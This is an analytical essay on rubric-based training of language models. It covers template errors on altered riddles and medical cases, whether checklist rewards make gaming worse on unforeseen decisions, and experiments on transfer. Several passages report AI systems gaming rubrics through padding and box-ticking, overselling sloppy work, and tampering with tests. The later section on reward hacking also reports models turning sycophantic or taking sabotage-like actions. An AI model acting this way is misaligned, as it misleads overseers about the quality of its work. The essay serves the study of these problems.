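Riddles show how a familiar case can interfere with judging a new one. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) takes 30 well-known riddles and changes a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and simple counting explains it.

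Nine models solved 84.9 per cent of the original riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. The 100 human participants showed the reverse pattern, solving 50.5 per cent of the originals and 80.5 per cent of the altered versions. Most of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The more of a riddle a model could recite from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro again adapted best.

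The models answered these riddles without an extended reasoning stage, which might have helped them notice the change. However, extended reasoning does not reliably prevent the error. *MedEinst* found high trap rates in reasoning models too, and *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes such models overriding conditions stated in a problem and solving a more familiar version instead.

### Is rubric training to blame?

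None of these tests compared the same model with and without rubric training, so they show that models force cases into familiar types but not that rubrics cause it. The riddle results suggest that a model can do this without a rubric, because it has seen the standard version of the riddle many times.

Baichuan-M2 had the highest trap rate in *MedEinst* and was trained with rubrics, which might seem to be the cause. According to the developers' report, *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a separate model generated a rubric for each medical prompt. The developers noticed that answers tended to "cover everything", and they added a reward for brevity that only high-scoring answers could earn. They also found their first machine-written rubrics too uniform, so they had clinicians select criteria that reflected the particular case.

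One model is not enough to show whether rubric training strengthens a preference for common diagnoses. Baichuan-M2's developers also trained it on medical texts, two million sample answers, questions with checkable answers and simulated consultations. Any of these could have strengthened the preference, and *MedEinst* did not test a version without the rubric stage. The rubrics also varied from case to case and included penalties, unlike a single fixed checklist.

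The model did not do unusually badly on other tests either. It answered 37.2 per cent of Hou and colleagues' altered questions correctly, close to the 38.3 per cent average for medical models. On HealthBench's criteria for context awareness it scored 48.0, the highest among the models its developers compared. That result is weaker evidence for rubric training than it seems, because HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics. A proper test would train two copies of one model, one with rubric rewards and one without, and compare their trap rates.

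### Making a model check the evidence

A fixed procedure can also work against templates. Chen and colleagues put Qwen3-32B through the same sequence of steps for every patient. The model lists five likely diagnoses and, separately, the facts of the case, marking each as present, absent or not mentioned. It searches medical databases for evidence that distinguishes the candidates. For each diagnosis it then asks what else should be true of the patient, and looks for that in the account. The candidates receive a score:

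S(d) = a × (matching facts) − b × (conflicting facts) − c × (expected facts that are missing)

The letters a, b and c are fixed weights. Finally, the model reviews its initial assessment, these scores and similar cases from stored worked examples before it decides. With the full system, the trap rate fell from 43.5 to 33.8 per cent, and the share of pairs with both cases correct rose from 11.9 to 24.2 per cent.

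Without the stored examples and the disease summaries built from them, the trap rate was 38.3 per cent, so the steps that check evidence account for a little over half of this improvement. The examples came from a companion set that the researchers had built in the same way as the test, so the full system had practised on similar material, with GPT-5 correcting the model's mistakes.

Adewuyi and colleagues tried a simpler procedure with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The procedure extracts the important facts from the patient's account, checks whether the retrieved reference texts cover each one, and searches again for those they don't. The trap rate fell from 25.8 to 20.3 per cent, but with so few pairs this is a difference of about ten cases, which could be partly chance. In a separate breakdown with GPT-4o, detecting the gaps without searching again left the trap rate unchanged at 39.4 per cent.

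Both procedures guided models while they answered but did not serve as training rewards. If a rubric gave credit for the same steps, those steps could become padding.

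## Why an unforeseen decision might make gaming worse

A clot in a young smoker's lung may be unexpected for a diagnostic model, but whoever wrote the medical rubric could easily have prepared for it. Other decisions arise from events that the rubric's writer did not foresee either. Suppose a fire destroys supplier Y's plant at nine in the morning. The factory has three days' stock of Y's part, and supplier X could not start deliveries for five weeks. A broker is offering six weeks' supply at three times the usual price, but will hold it only until ten, when it goes to another buyer. The purchasing agent receives this news along with the usual file.

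The company wrote its six criteria for purchases that take weeks. They can fail here in four ways:

| Problem with the rubric | How it arises after the fire |
|---|---|
| A decisive item is missing | No criterion asks whether the broker's parts fit the company's machines. |
| A listed item does not apply | The memo must cite two facts about each supplier from the file, but Y's delivery record no longer predicts anything. |
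| Meeting an item does harm | To name a third alternative, the agent asks other firms for quotes and waits 50 minutes. The manager reads the memo too late. |
| The weights are wrong | Having someone call the broker before ten matters more than everything else, yet it earns a sixth of the reward, as much as naming a trade-off. |

An unforeseen decision is one with at least one of these problems. It need not be new to the agent. For example, signs of insolvency might appear in hundreds of training files without the rubric ever covering them, and training would then directly reward the wrong memos. New situations don't always cause trouble either, since the six criteria may work well for the company's first purchase from Brazil. The fire is harder to reason about because it happens after training has ended, so any harm has to come from habits the agent learned on other decisions.

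### Three senses of "worse"

Gaming might be more frequent on unforeseen decisions than on ordinary ones. Researchers could check this by counting a behaviour, such as naming a third alternative that nobody would choose, in both kinds of memo. They would have to count the behaviour itself, not how often it is labelled "box-ticking". Collecting a third quote is useful for an ordinary purchase but pointless after the fire, so an agent that always collects one would seem to game more in emergencies even though its behaviour was the same.

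An unforeseen decision might also make gaming more harmful without making it more frequent. If the agent collects a third quote for every memo, the habit wastes a little time on most days, but on the day of the fire it loses the company its only replacement parts. Researchers would need to measure how much worse the habit made the decision, rather than how often it appeared.

Gaming might also be harder to detect. A judge with the usual rubric gives the late memo six out of six, and reviewers have no earlier fires to compare it with. Memos about unforeseen decisions are also rare. If they make up one in 200, a random audit of 100 memos has only a 39 per cent chance of including any. But people notice an idle factory, so the worst failures may be easier to find afterwards than the harmless ones.

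Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems often oversell their work and make sloppy results look good, mostly on tasks that are difficult, large, or hard to check with a program. Many unforeseen decisions fit that description, so gaming may be more common there and harder to detect. But this is one person's experience, and harder tasks also give a model more failures to cover up.

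### The argument and a small model

The main argument that unforeseen decisions make gaming worse has three premises:

1. Training rewards an agent only for what the rubric lists.
2. The habits that the agent learns persist on decisions that nobody grades.
3. On unforeseen decisions, the listed items track quality less well.

The habits therefore do more harm on unforeseen decisions, but the premises don't imply that gaming becomes more frequent or harder to detect.

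A little arithmetic shows how the argument works. Suppose an agent has one unit of effort to divide between the matters on the list and everything else:

Quality = a × (effort on listed matters) + (1 − a) × (effort on the rest)

The number a, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the listed matters count in a particular decision. Let it be 0.9 for an ordinary purchase and 0.4 for the fire:

| Share of effort on the list | Quality, ordinary purchase | Quality, fire | Loss |
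|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Three quarters | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If an agent puts a share x of its effort into the list, it loses (2x − 1) times the fall in a. The loss is the full 0.5 if all its effort goes into the list, and zero if it splits its effort evenly.

This doesn't make the even split a better policy. After the fire, the agent that serves only the list is behind by just 0.1, and on ordinary purchases it is ahead by 0.4. With these numbers it does better on average unless more than 80 per cent of all decisions are unforeseen. If one decision in twenty is unforeseen, the stakes in those decisions would have to be more than 76 times as high for the even split to do better. That is possible, since a fire can close a factory, unlike a slightly worse price for screws, but it would need evidence from the company in question. An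 agent that recognised the fire as unusual and put all its effort into the unlisted matters would do better than either, with a quality of 0.6.

The model also treats effort on the list as honest work, which box-ticking isn't. Suppose the agent that serves only the list wastes a fifth of its effort on empty ticks. If it had used that effort to do the listed work properly, quality would have been 0.18 higher on the ordinary purchase but only 0.08 higher after the fire, because the listed work matters less then. If it had spent that effort on the neglected matters, the gains would have been 0.02 and 0.12. The argument therefore holds for gaming that takes attention away from unlisted matters, but not for gaming that replaces honest work on the list. An empty tick can even do less harm than honest work. An agent that writes "or do nothing" as its third alternative wastes a few seconds, whereas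 one that sincerely looks for a third supplier misses the broker's deadline.

The underlying idea comes from economics. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can be better than a bonus. In one of the paper's examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect their pupils' curiosity.

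The comparison with employees has limits. A language model can often cover more matters by writing a longer memo, so its effort is less scarce than a teacher's. After the fire, though, there is only an hour, and the manager's attention is limited. A teacher can also go back to encouraging curiosity once she knows the bonus has ended, whereas rubric training changes the agent itself.

### Can a rubric ask what is unusual?

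Training can reinforce good habits that the rubric doesn't list, because GRPO reinforces whole answers. Such a habit can spread if it tends to appear in high-scoring memos. For example, an agent that learns to read files closely so it can cite more facts may also notice more warnings.

A rubric can also cover surprises in general terms. The company could add the criterion "The memo states what is unusual about this case and changes the analysis accordingly". OpenAI uses similarly broad guidance in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls such guidance "decision rubrics", but presents them as aids to interpretation, not as lists for adding up points. The one on side effects tells a model to minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises and prefer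 approaches that it can undo, while balancing these aims against finishing the task quickly and well. This guidance applies to a fire even if nobody foresaw one, and might lead the agent to ask whether the broker would sell two weeks' supply now and reserve the rest.

A general criterion like this weakens the premise without removing it. The rubric's author did not foresee the fire, so the judge has to work out alone what a good response to it contains, and judges often credit an answer for mentioning an item without acting on it. A memo that opens with "This case is unusual because of the fire" and continues with the standard comparison of suppliers could well earn the point. On ordinary files, the agent might learn to invent peculiarities to satisfy the same criterion. It would also be only one of seven criteria, so an agent that ignored it could still score 0.86.

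### Do habits persist when nobody grades?

An agent can keep its habits without a motive, because its weights stay the same after training whether or not a judge reads the memo. The medical models that learned to write very long answers also wrote them for test prompts that earned no reward, but those prompts resembled the training prompts. An urgent message about a fire may look so unlike a supplier file that the agent leaves out the six headings, and it might respond much as the starting model would have. Gaming would then be less frequent on unforeseen decisions.

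Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, describes two ways of guiding a model. A developer can encourage it to follow clear rules and decision procedures, or can cultivate good judgment and sound values that it applies in context. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, much as people trust an experienced professional to work without a rigid checklist. It also suspects that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of itself.

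Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, which is critical of Anthropic's approach, quotes the company's worry that a model that learns always to recommend professional help might come to see itself as caring more about "bureaucratic box-ticking" than about helping. If that is right, the purchasing agent could learn from its training to treat every task as an examination. That would be worse than learning the six headings, and the habit would persist even in situations that look nothing like a supplier file.

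The constitution presents this as Anthropic's current understanding, and it is an argument rather than a measured result. It is also unclear how well the argument applies to rubric rewards. Anthropic is particularly concerned about rules that a model learns without an explanation, but an agent in rubric training often sees neither the reasons nor the rubric. This could make the poor generalisation worse, since nothing connects the third alternative with the purpose of having choices. Or it could make the problem milder, since an agent that has never seen a rule may pick up a few phrases without drawing any conclusion about what sort of agent it is.

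The premise doesn't depend on self-conception, though. OpenAI's more modest point is hard to dispute. A model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes. On ordinary files, an agent that names three alternatives because a manager needs choices is indistinguishable from one that does so because memos with three scored higher. When time is short, the first would stop at two, but the second has no reason to.

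### Rules or judgment

If narrow training generalises badly, one response is to train for judgment instead. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the document, says the company's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic now wants to explain its reasons, to help models apply broad principles in novel situations where following rules mechanically would fail.

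OpenAI gave a similar reason for revising its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company reorganised the guidance around five values, added a section on using context, and dropped much of the detailed advice on style.

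The revised text, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". A model that privately decides what people really want replaces their judgment with its own. After the fire, the agent would fail in the first way if it delivered a complete six-part memo at 9.55, and in the second if it bought the parts itself because it predicted that the manager would agree. It could avoid both by telling the manager at once that the offer ends at ten, recommending a call, and saying that it has skipped the usual comparison.

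It is unclear how much the revision will change in practice. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He describes it as a set of principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic emphasizes character. He also objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. That would matter a lot here, because an agent facing an unforeseen decision has little else to guide it.

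There is also a strong case for rules, and both companies keep some. Anthropic accepts that clear rules make a model's behaviour more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make the model harder to manipulate. Resistance to manipulation is especially important in emergencies. A caller who insists there is no time for the usual checks may be a broker with a real deadline or a fraudster with an invented one. An agent with a firm rule against paying an unverified bank account is safer from the fraudster than one that decides case by case which checks to skip in an emergency.

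OpenAI argued for explicit guidance in March 2026. It said a written target lets people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a fault or intended, reduces variation between similar prompts, and gives evaluators something to test. In its view, more intelligent models would still need one, because intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs a model should make between competing values. The company compares the Model Spec with a constitution and its case law, in which courts add rulings as unanticipated cases arise. It also concedes that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

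Lawyers call this dispute the choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as "drive with due care." The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* places Anthropic's document mostly among the standards and describes consequences far beyond drafting style. Some of these may be legal. An article in Lawfare suggests that if Claude caused harm, Anthropic could defend its approach by arguing that no rulebook anticipates every dangerous scenario. The Integrity Institute questions whether the model should be described as exercising judgment at all, even if it can approximate human judgment in narrow cases.

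Much of the case for rules doesn't extend to checklists like the one for purchasing. OpenAI describes its own hard rules, which users can't override, as mostly prohibitions. "Never pay an unverified account" makes as much sense during a fire as on any other day, and the agent can't satisfy it by adding a paragraph. By contrast, the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined put about nine tenths of their weight on including things. "Name three alternatives" is predictable and easy to check, but it doesn't protect anyone from fraud, and it can stop making sense when circumstances change.

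### Do the six requirements fit every decision?

Advocates of decision quality could reject the remaining premise, that the listed items track quality less well on unforeseen decisions, because they hold that the six requirements apply to every decision. The fire seems to bear them out:

| Requirement | What it means after the fire | What the rubric's wording demands |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Whether to accept the broker's offer by ten | The same |
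| Alternatives | Accept it, or stop production until X delivers | A third alternative |
| Information | Whether the parts fit | Two facts about each supplier from the file |
| Values and trade-offs | Triple the price against five weeks of lost production | The same |
| Reasoning | One decisive reason may be enough | Two reasons |
| Commitment to action | Someone calls the broker now | The same |

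All six of the framework's requirements still apply. The problem is the wording that makes them checkable. "Creative alternatives" doesn't specify a number, and the framework requires only as many as are worth developing. After the fire, that may be two. Requiring "at least three" makes the judge's task easier, but that number suits ordinary purchases.

The company could instead write "as many alternatives as the time allows". This suits both the fire and the ordinary purchase, but the judge must now estimate how much time there was and how many alternatives a competent buyer would have found in it. The new wording reduces error from the rubric but allows more error from the judge, so whether it is an improvement depends on how good the judge is.

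The loss of tracking can be expressed as a number. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, proposed having a language model write new criteria for each prompt. As part of their argument, they use a standard result from statistics. If R is an answer's true quality and a criterion has correlation ρ with it, then the best linear prediction of quality from that criterion leaves an average squared error of:

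Var(R) × (1 − ρ²)

Var(R), the variance of R, is the error left if one ignores the criterion and always guesses the average quality. A criterion with a correlation of 0.8 therefore accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in quality, and one with a correlation of 0.3 for only 9 per cent. Gupta and colleagues cite bullet points, which may accompany correct answers in one field but have nothing to do with correctness in mathematical proofs. Some criteria can do harm in a new setting. A rubric for factual consistency suits question answering but may penalise the invention that a story needs.

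A good checklist may track quality better in a crisis than on a quiet day, if someone foresaw that kind of crisis when writing the list. Pilots, for example, use checklists in foreseen emergencies because people under stress forget obvious steps.

The premise is close to true by definition, since a decision counts as unforeseen only if the rubric omits, misapplies or misweights something, or rewards harm. The definition doesn't establish how common such decisions are or how much less closely the rubric's scores track quality in those cases. A rubric with one bad item out of six may still rank most memos correctly.

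### A theorem about finite lists

Gupta and colleagues also proved a theorem that seems to settle the matter against fixed rubrics. For any finite list of criteria, there is some standard of quality that no weighted sum of those criteria can track, whatever the weights. In symbols, for any criteria c₁ to cₙ there is a true reward R, with a variance above zero, such that:

minimum of E[(R − α₁c₁ − … − αₙcₙ − β)²] = Var(R)

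E is the average over all pairs of prompts and answers, and the minimum is over all choices of the weights α₁ to αₙ and the constant β. The left side is the smallest error that any weighted sum can achieve. By the theorem, this equals the error from always guessing the average, so the criteria do not reduce the error.

The proof uses a space with one dimension for every distinct pair of a prompt and an answer. Each criterion assigns a number to every pair, which makes it a direction in this space. The n criteria and the constant together span at most n + 1 dimensions, so if there are more than n + 1 pairs, at least one direction is at right angles to all of them. Being at right angles in this space means having zero correlation, so a standard of quality that varies only along that direction is uncorrelated with every criterion in the rubric.

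The fire provides a small example. Suppose a rubric has two items, whether the memo names three alternatives and whether the decision leaves time to spare, and quality depends on whether they match:

| Three alternatives | Time to spare | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 1 |

If all four combinations are equally common, half of the memos with three alternatives are good, and so are half of those without. Time to spare, taken alone, makes no difference either. No weighting of the two items predicts quality better than guessing 0.5 every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.25, equal to the variance in quality.

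Yet someone who reads the same two columns can predict quality perfectly with the rule "three alternatives if there is time, fewer if there isn't". The theorem covers only weighted sums, which is how rubric rewards are usually calculated. It doesn't apply to a judge who considers how the items fit together.

The proof's larger limitation is that it shows only that such a standard exists. The standard is constructed after the criteria are fixed, specifically so that they fail to track it, and nothing guarantees that anyone would care about quality in that sense. Conversely, for any standard of quality, one criterion tracks it perfectly, namely "the answer is good by this standard", but this also tells us little about actual rubrics. A purchasing company wants parts that fit, arrive on time and cost a reasonable amount, and it chose its criteria because they are usually related to those goals.

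Gupta and colleagues offer the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of their performance in real settings. Chen and colleagues go further, claiming in their survey that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with true quality approaches zero, however carefully someone designs it. The theorem doesn't support this claim because it doesn't assign probabilities to different standards. People don't choose what they want from a supplier at random. If they did, drawing from all the possible standards, the claim would be roughly right. With 1,000 equally common pairs, six criteria would then account on average for at most about 0.6 per cent of the variation in quality.

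The theorem doesn't favour criteria written afresh for each prompt either. A system that writes new criteria still gives each pair of prompt and answer a total score, and the theorem can treat that total as a single criterion. The adaptive system therefore misses some standard of quality as completely as the fixed list misses another. Gupta and colleagues conjecture informally that adaptive criteria avoid the problem, reasoning that a system free to add criteria could find one that captures whatever the new task requires. It could, but only if the model that writes the criteria recognises what is different about the task, as the purchasing agent must when the plant burns down.

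## What experiments show about unforeseen cases

Researchers have tested many rubric-trained models on material from outside their training. The tests differ in how far that material lies from the training tasks:

| Test material | Example for the purchasing agent | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | Two new suppliers, with a rubric for that file | By the new rubric |
| A new field | Advice on hiring, with a rubric for hiring | By the new rubric |
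| A task without a rubric | A multiple-choice exam on contract law | By an answer key |
| An unforeseen decision | The fire at supplier Y | By experts, because the old checklist no longer fits |

No published experiment seems to have compared models before and after rubric training on decisions that their checklist fits badly. Only such decisions directly test whether gaming gets worse in situations the rubric's writers did not expect. The existing evidence comes from tests closer to the training tasks. Some tests use new cases or a new field, but someone has already worked out what matters there and written criteria for it. Others are exams, which show whether a model has kept its knowledge but give it no checklist to game.

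### New cases and new fields

Rubric training usually raises scores on new prompts that have their own rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts with many interlocking instructions. The share of criteria the model met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent. It also passed more tasks on two tests from other developers, AdvancedIF (from 28.2 to 36.6 per cent) and MultiChallenge (from 41.1 to 51.2 per cent). The largest gain was in following instructions over a whole conversation, even though every training prompt was a single message.

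These figures come from one training run. Both outside tests also grade answers against rubrics, so an agent that had only learned to satisfy judges could do well on them too. The researchers read answers from before and after training to look for empty claims of compliance. They saw no systematic decline in quality, but they did not measure it. The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and those in *Rubric Dropout* showed that a judge that scores against a rubric can easily miss such a decline.

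Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, tested a larger step, from general chat to medicine. They trained three small models on about 2,000 questions from real chatbot users, with one fixed rubric for each question. They then tested the models on the 1,000 healthcare conversations of HealthBench-Hard, which GPT-4.1 graded by physicians' criteria. All three improved:

| Model | Average of five qualities | Accuracy | Completeness | Communication |
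|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.1 → 27.5 | 19.6 → 21.0 | 10.4 → 14.0 | 46.1 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 → 31.8 | 22.4 → 22.9 | 13.9 → 19.3 | 51.1 → 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 → 37.7 | 33.8 → 34.1 | 23.4 → 26.7 | 54.5 → 57.3 |

Box-ticking could explain part of this, because HealthBench scores are weighted sums. Completeness rose by about 4 points on average and accuracy by less than 1, as one would expect if the models had learned to cover more ground. Yang and colleagues also counted any negative score for a quality as zero, which hides some of the damage from the worst answers. But communication improved almost as much as completeness, which padding alone would be unlikely to cause.

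Yang and colleagues' results on general chat help to separate the two explanations. In AlpacaEval, a judge without a rubric compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by 19.3 points, but by only 9.5 after a statistical correction for length. The correction barely changed Qwen3-4B's gain (3.5 points before, 3.8 after). Longer answers probably explain much of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain, but real improvement remains in both models. The paper reports no such correction for the medical answers.

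### Exams and other tests without a rubric

A multiple-choice exam avoids this problem, because padding can't turn a wrong option into a right one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave its medical models MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and its science models GPQA-Diamond:

| Exam | Questions | Qwen3-4B before training | Change | Qwen3-8B before training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
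| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.2 | −2.6 | 69.0 | −0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 41.1 | +3.6 | 42.9 | +6.9 |

The science gains suggest that the models learned something real from their rubrics, and Gunjal and colleagues also saw an improvement on GPQA-Diamond. But the exam has only 198 questions, so a gain of 3.6 points is about seven more correct answers. Scores also vary a lot between training runs. In three pairs of runs with the smaller model, training with the ordinary rubric reward produced scores that ranged from 5.6 points higher to 6.6 points lower than training with the paper's alternative.

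The medical losses are also small, at about 33 questions for the smaller model and two or three for the larger. Training without rubrics can cause such losses too, since a copy of the smaller model that learned by imitating sample answers lost 5.7 points.

The same training lowered the smaller medical model's MedQA score by 2.6 points and the appropriateness of its open-ended advice by 28 points. The model evidently kept most of its medical knowledge, so the damage is probably in its choice of what to write. This is a bad sign for unforeseen decisions, which depend mostly on choosing what to write about, and no exam would reveal the problem.

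Agents have also improved on practical tasks that do not use the training rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports that, after training on simulated customer support, its large agent model scored 76.1 per cent on a test of retail customer service, up from 68.7 per cent. On Toolathlon, a collection of long and varied computer tasks, its score rose from 18.8 to 25.6 per cent. The share of Toolathlon tasks it solved in all three attempts nearly doubled, from 9.3 to 17.6 per cent, so occasional lucky successes do not explain all of the improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch's model also maintained its performance on IFEval, where a program checks the answers.

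### An old checklist and unfamiliar apps

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the missing test. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates by writing code. In one version, the reward came from a fixed list of 21 criteria that the researchers had prepared. GPT-5.4 judged what the agent had done without information about whether the task had succeeded.

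They then tested the agent on 168 ordinary AppWorld tasks, 417 harder ones that involved unfamiliar apps, and 97 customer-service tasks at a bank. These tests measured whether the agent had completed the task, without using the checklist. The table gives the percentage of successes:

| Source of the training reward | Ordinary tasks | Unfamiliar apps | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
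| Fixed checklist | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Criteria rewritten during training | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Actual success on the task | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |

The fixed checklist added 11.7 points on the ordinary tasks and 10.8 with unfamiliar apps, so nearly all of the gain carried over. In banking, it added only 3.6 points. In all three tests, the checklist did at least as well as rewarding actual success.

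Gandhi and colleagues argue that a rubric written once can't anticipate the many ways a long task may succeed or fail, but their results give this little support. Rewriting the criteria changed results by about one point in either direction. Their full system, which also assigns credit to individual steps, beat the fixed checklist by 4.2 points on ordinary tasks but by only 1.0 with unfamiliar apps. The lead should have been larger with unfamiliar apps if fixed criteria were a special handicap in new situations.

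The experiment is good evidence against the general claim that fixed rubrics transfer badly. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen decisions, because the researchers did not test whether the checklist suited the new tasks less well. Many habits of careful work, such as reading every page of a long list of results, are just as useful in an unfamiliar app. *DRACO*'s scoring also lets the judge mark a criterion as not applicable and leave it out of the total, which the purchasing rubric does not allow. The judge could also read the code that the agent ran, where a step is harder to fake than in a memo.

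### Criteria that fall behind the agent

The main evidence on the other side comes from *When the Critic Falls Behind*, by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026). They kept the model's weights fixed and improved an agent by changing its harness, which is the software around the model (its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules).

In each round of their system, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the model analyses the failures and writes criteria that describe recurring weaknesses. It then proposes changes to the harness that address the most important ones. In office work, for instance, an early criterion required the agent to run the scripts it had written. Later criteria required it to check that the output file existed and had the right name. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version that kept its initial criteria and another that had none.

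They tested all versions in five fields, including programming, mathematics and office work. The averages for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B were:

| Version of the agent | Tasks used for improvement (%) | Held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 54.6 | 44.2 |
| Improved without criteria | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| Improved with fixed criteria | 56.5 | 44.4 |
| Improved with updated criteria | 62.4 | 53.7 |

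Fixed criteria added 1.9 points on the tasks used for improvement and almost nothing on held-out tasks. They were slightly worse than no criteria. Chen and colleagues suggest that outdated criteria keep directing changes at problems the agent has already overcome. In office work, they measured the share of failures that at least one current criterion could detect. With fixed criteria, that share declined over the rounds, and performance on held-out tasks fell further behind performance on the tasks used for improvement. The share stayed high in most rounds when the criteria were updated.

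Results for individual fields are less consistent than the averages. With fixed criteria, the agent improved on held-out tasks in information retrieval (from 20.0 to 29.2 per cent) and software engineering (from 50.0 to 55.6), but got worse at writing code on both familiar and held-out tasks. Office work was the only field where it improved on familiar tasks (from 51.7 to 55.0 per cent) while declining on held-out ones (from 40 to 34). These changes amount to two more successes out of 60 and three fewer out of 50, which could easily be chance. The advantage of updating the criteria is more convincing because it is much larger.

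A smaller experiment in *RARE* (2026) found a similar advantage in actual training. The researchers trained a model to write scripts, using one shared rubric. They then continued training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the old rubric and once with a version revised in light of the three latest steps. GPT-5.4 scored both models on fixed measures. The model trained with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after 5 steps and 0.79 points higher after 20.

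In these two experiments the rubric became outdated because the agent had changed, whereas the purchasing rubric becomes unsuitable because the fire changes the situation. The held-out tasks in *When the Critic Falls Behind* came from the same five fields as the others. Its criteria guided changes to the harness instead of serving as a reward, so the agent had nothing to gain from ticking boxes. The experiment is a reason to revise criteria regularly, but it provides little evidence about gaming.

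### Does learned gaming spread?

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) is the best-known experiment on whether an agent that learns to game one task will also game different ones. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained on examples of gaming in low-stakes tasks found new ways to game other tasks, and some also misbehaved more broadly. The survey links this to a later study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks in a company's real training environments. Those models went on to cooperate with malicious goals and take actions resembling sabotage.

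In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues measured how far training a model in one kind of gaming increases another. Training a model to game programming tasks, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program, raised its rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, although it received no reward for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming in programming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. The researchers deliberately trained these models to exploit the reward and avoid detection, so ordinary rubric training may have a much weaker effect.

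*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reduced cheating on programming tasks by shifting a model's internal activity in a particular direction. After some retuning, the same adjustments reduced gaming on 309 non-programming examples from *School of Reward Hacks*. Different kinds of gaming may therefore share some internal mechanism, which would help to explain why one leads to another.

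Gaming can spread without becoming more frequent in less familiar situations. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in one environment also cheated on two other sets of programming problems, but less often on the harder set. The researchers think cheating is more difficult there. An agent whose gaming habits need a familiar setting could likewise game less when it faces an unforeseen decision.

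Tampering with a test is also more blatant than adding an empty third alternative to a memo. These studies make it plausible that agents carry habits from rubric training into unforeseen decisions, which is one premise of the argument that such decisions make gaming worse. The studies don't measure how much harm the habits do there.

### The missing experiment

The purchasing company could measure that harm itself by giving the starting model and the trained model the same two sets of files, one with ordinary purchases and one with unforeseen decisions such as the fire. To keep the sets comparable, it could make each unforeseen case by changing a few facts in an ordinary file, much as *MedEinst* altered its patients' histories. Experienced buyers would confirm in advance that the checklist fails on each altered file.

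Other buyers would then grade the decisions from 0 to 100 without seeing the checklist or knowing which model wrote which memo. Suppose they gave these average grades (the numbers are invented):

| | Foreseen decisions | Unforeseen decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 55 |
| Trained model | 58 | 40 |
| Loss after training | 2 | 15 |

Extra loss on unforeseen decisions = (55 − 40) − (60 − 58) = 13

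Measuring the effect of training requires testing the starting model too. The trained model does 18 points worse on unforeseen decisions than on foreseen ones, but the starting model also does 5 points worse, because the unforeseen decisions are harder. Only the remaining 13 points can be due to training.

An extra loss of 13 points would not prove that the checklist caused it. The company could train another copy of the model on the same files, with a judge's overall rating as the reward. If that copy also lost 13 points, the likelier cause would be the narrow range of training files. To find out whether gaming was involved, researchers could remove the empty passages from both sets of memos and have new graders assess them. This test would miss some harm, because deleting a useless third alternative doesn't recover the 50 minutes the agent spent looking for it.

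Blind grading would be difficult if the trained model always used the same six headings. An editor could put all the memos into one layout, but a cluttered layout may be part of what makes a memo bad. It would be safer to have one group of buyers grade the original memos and another grade the edited versions.

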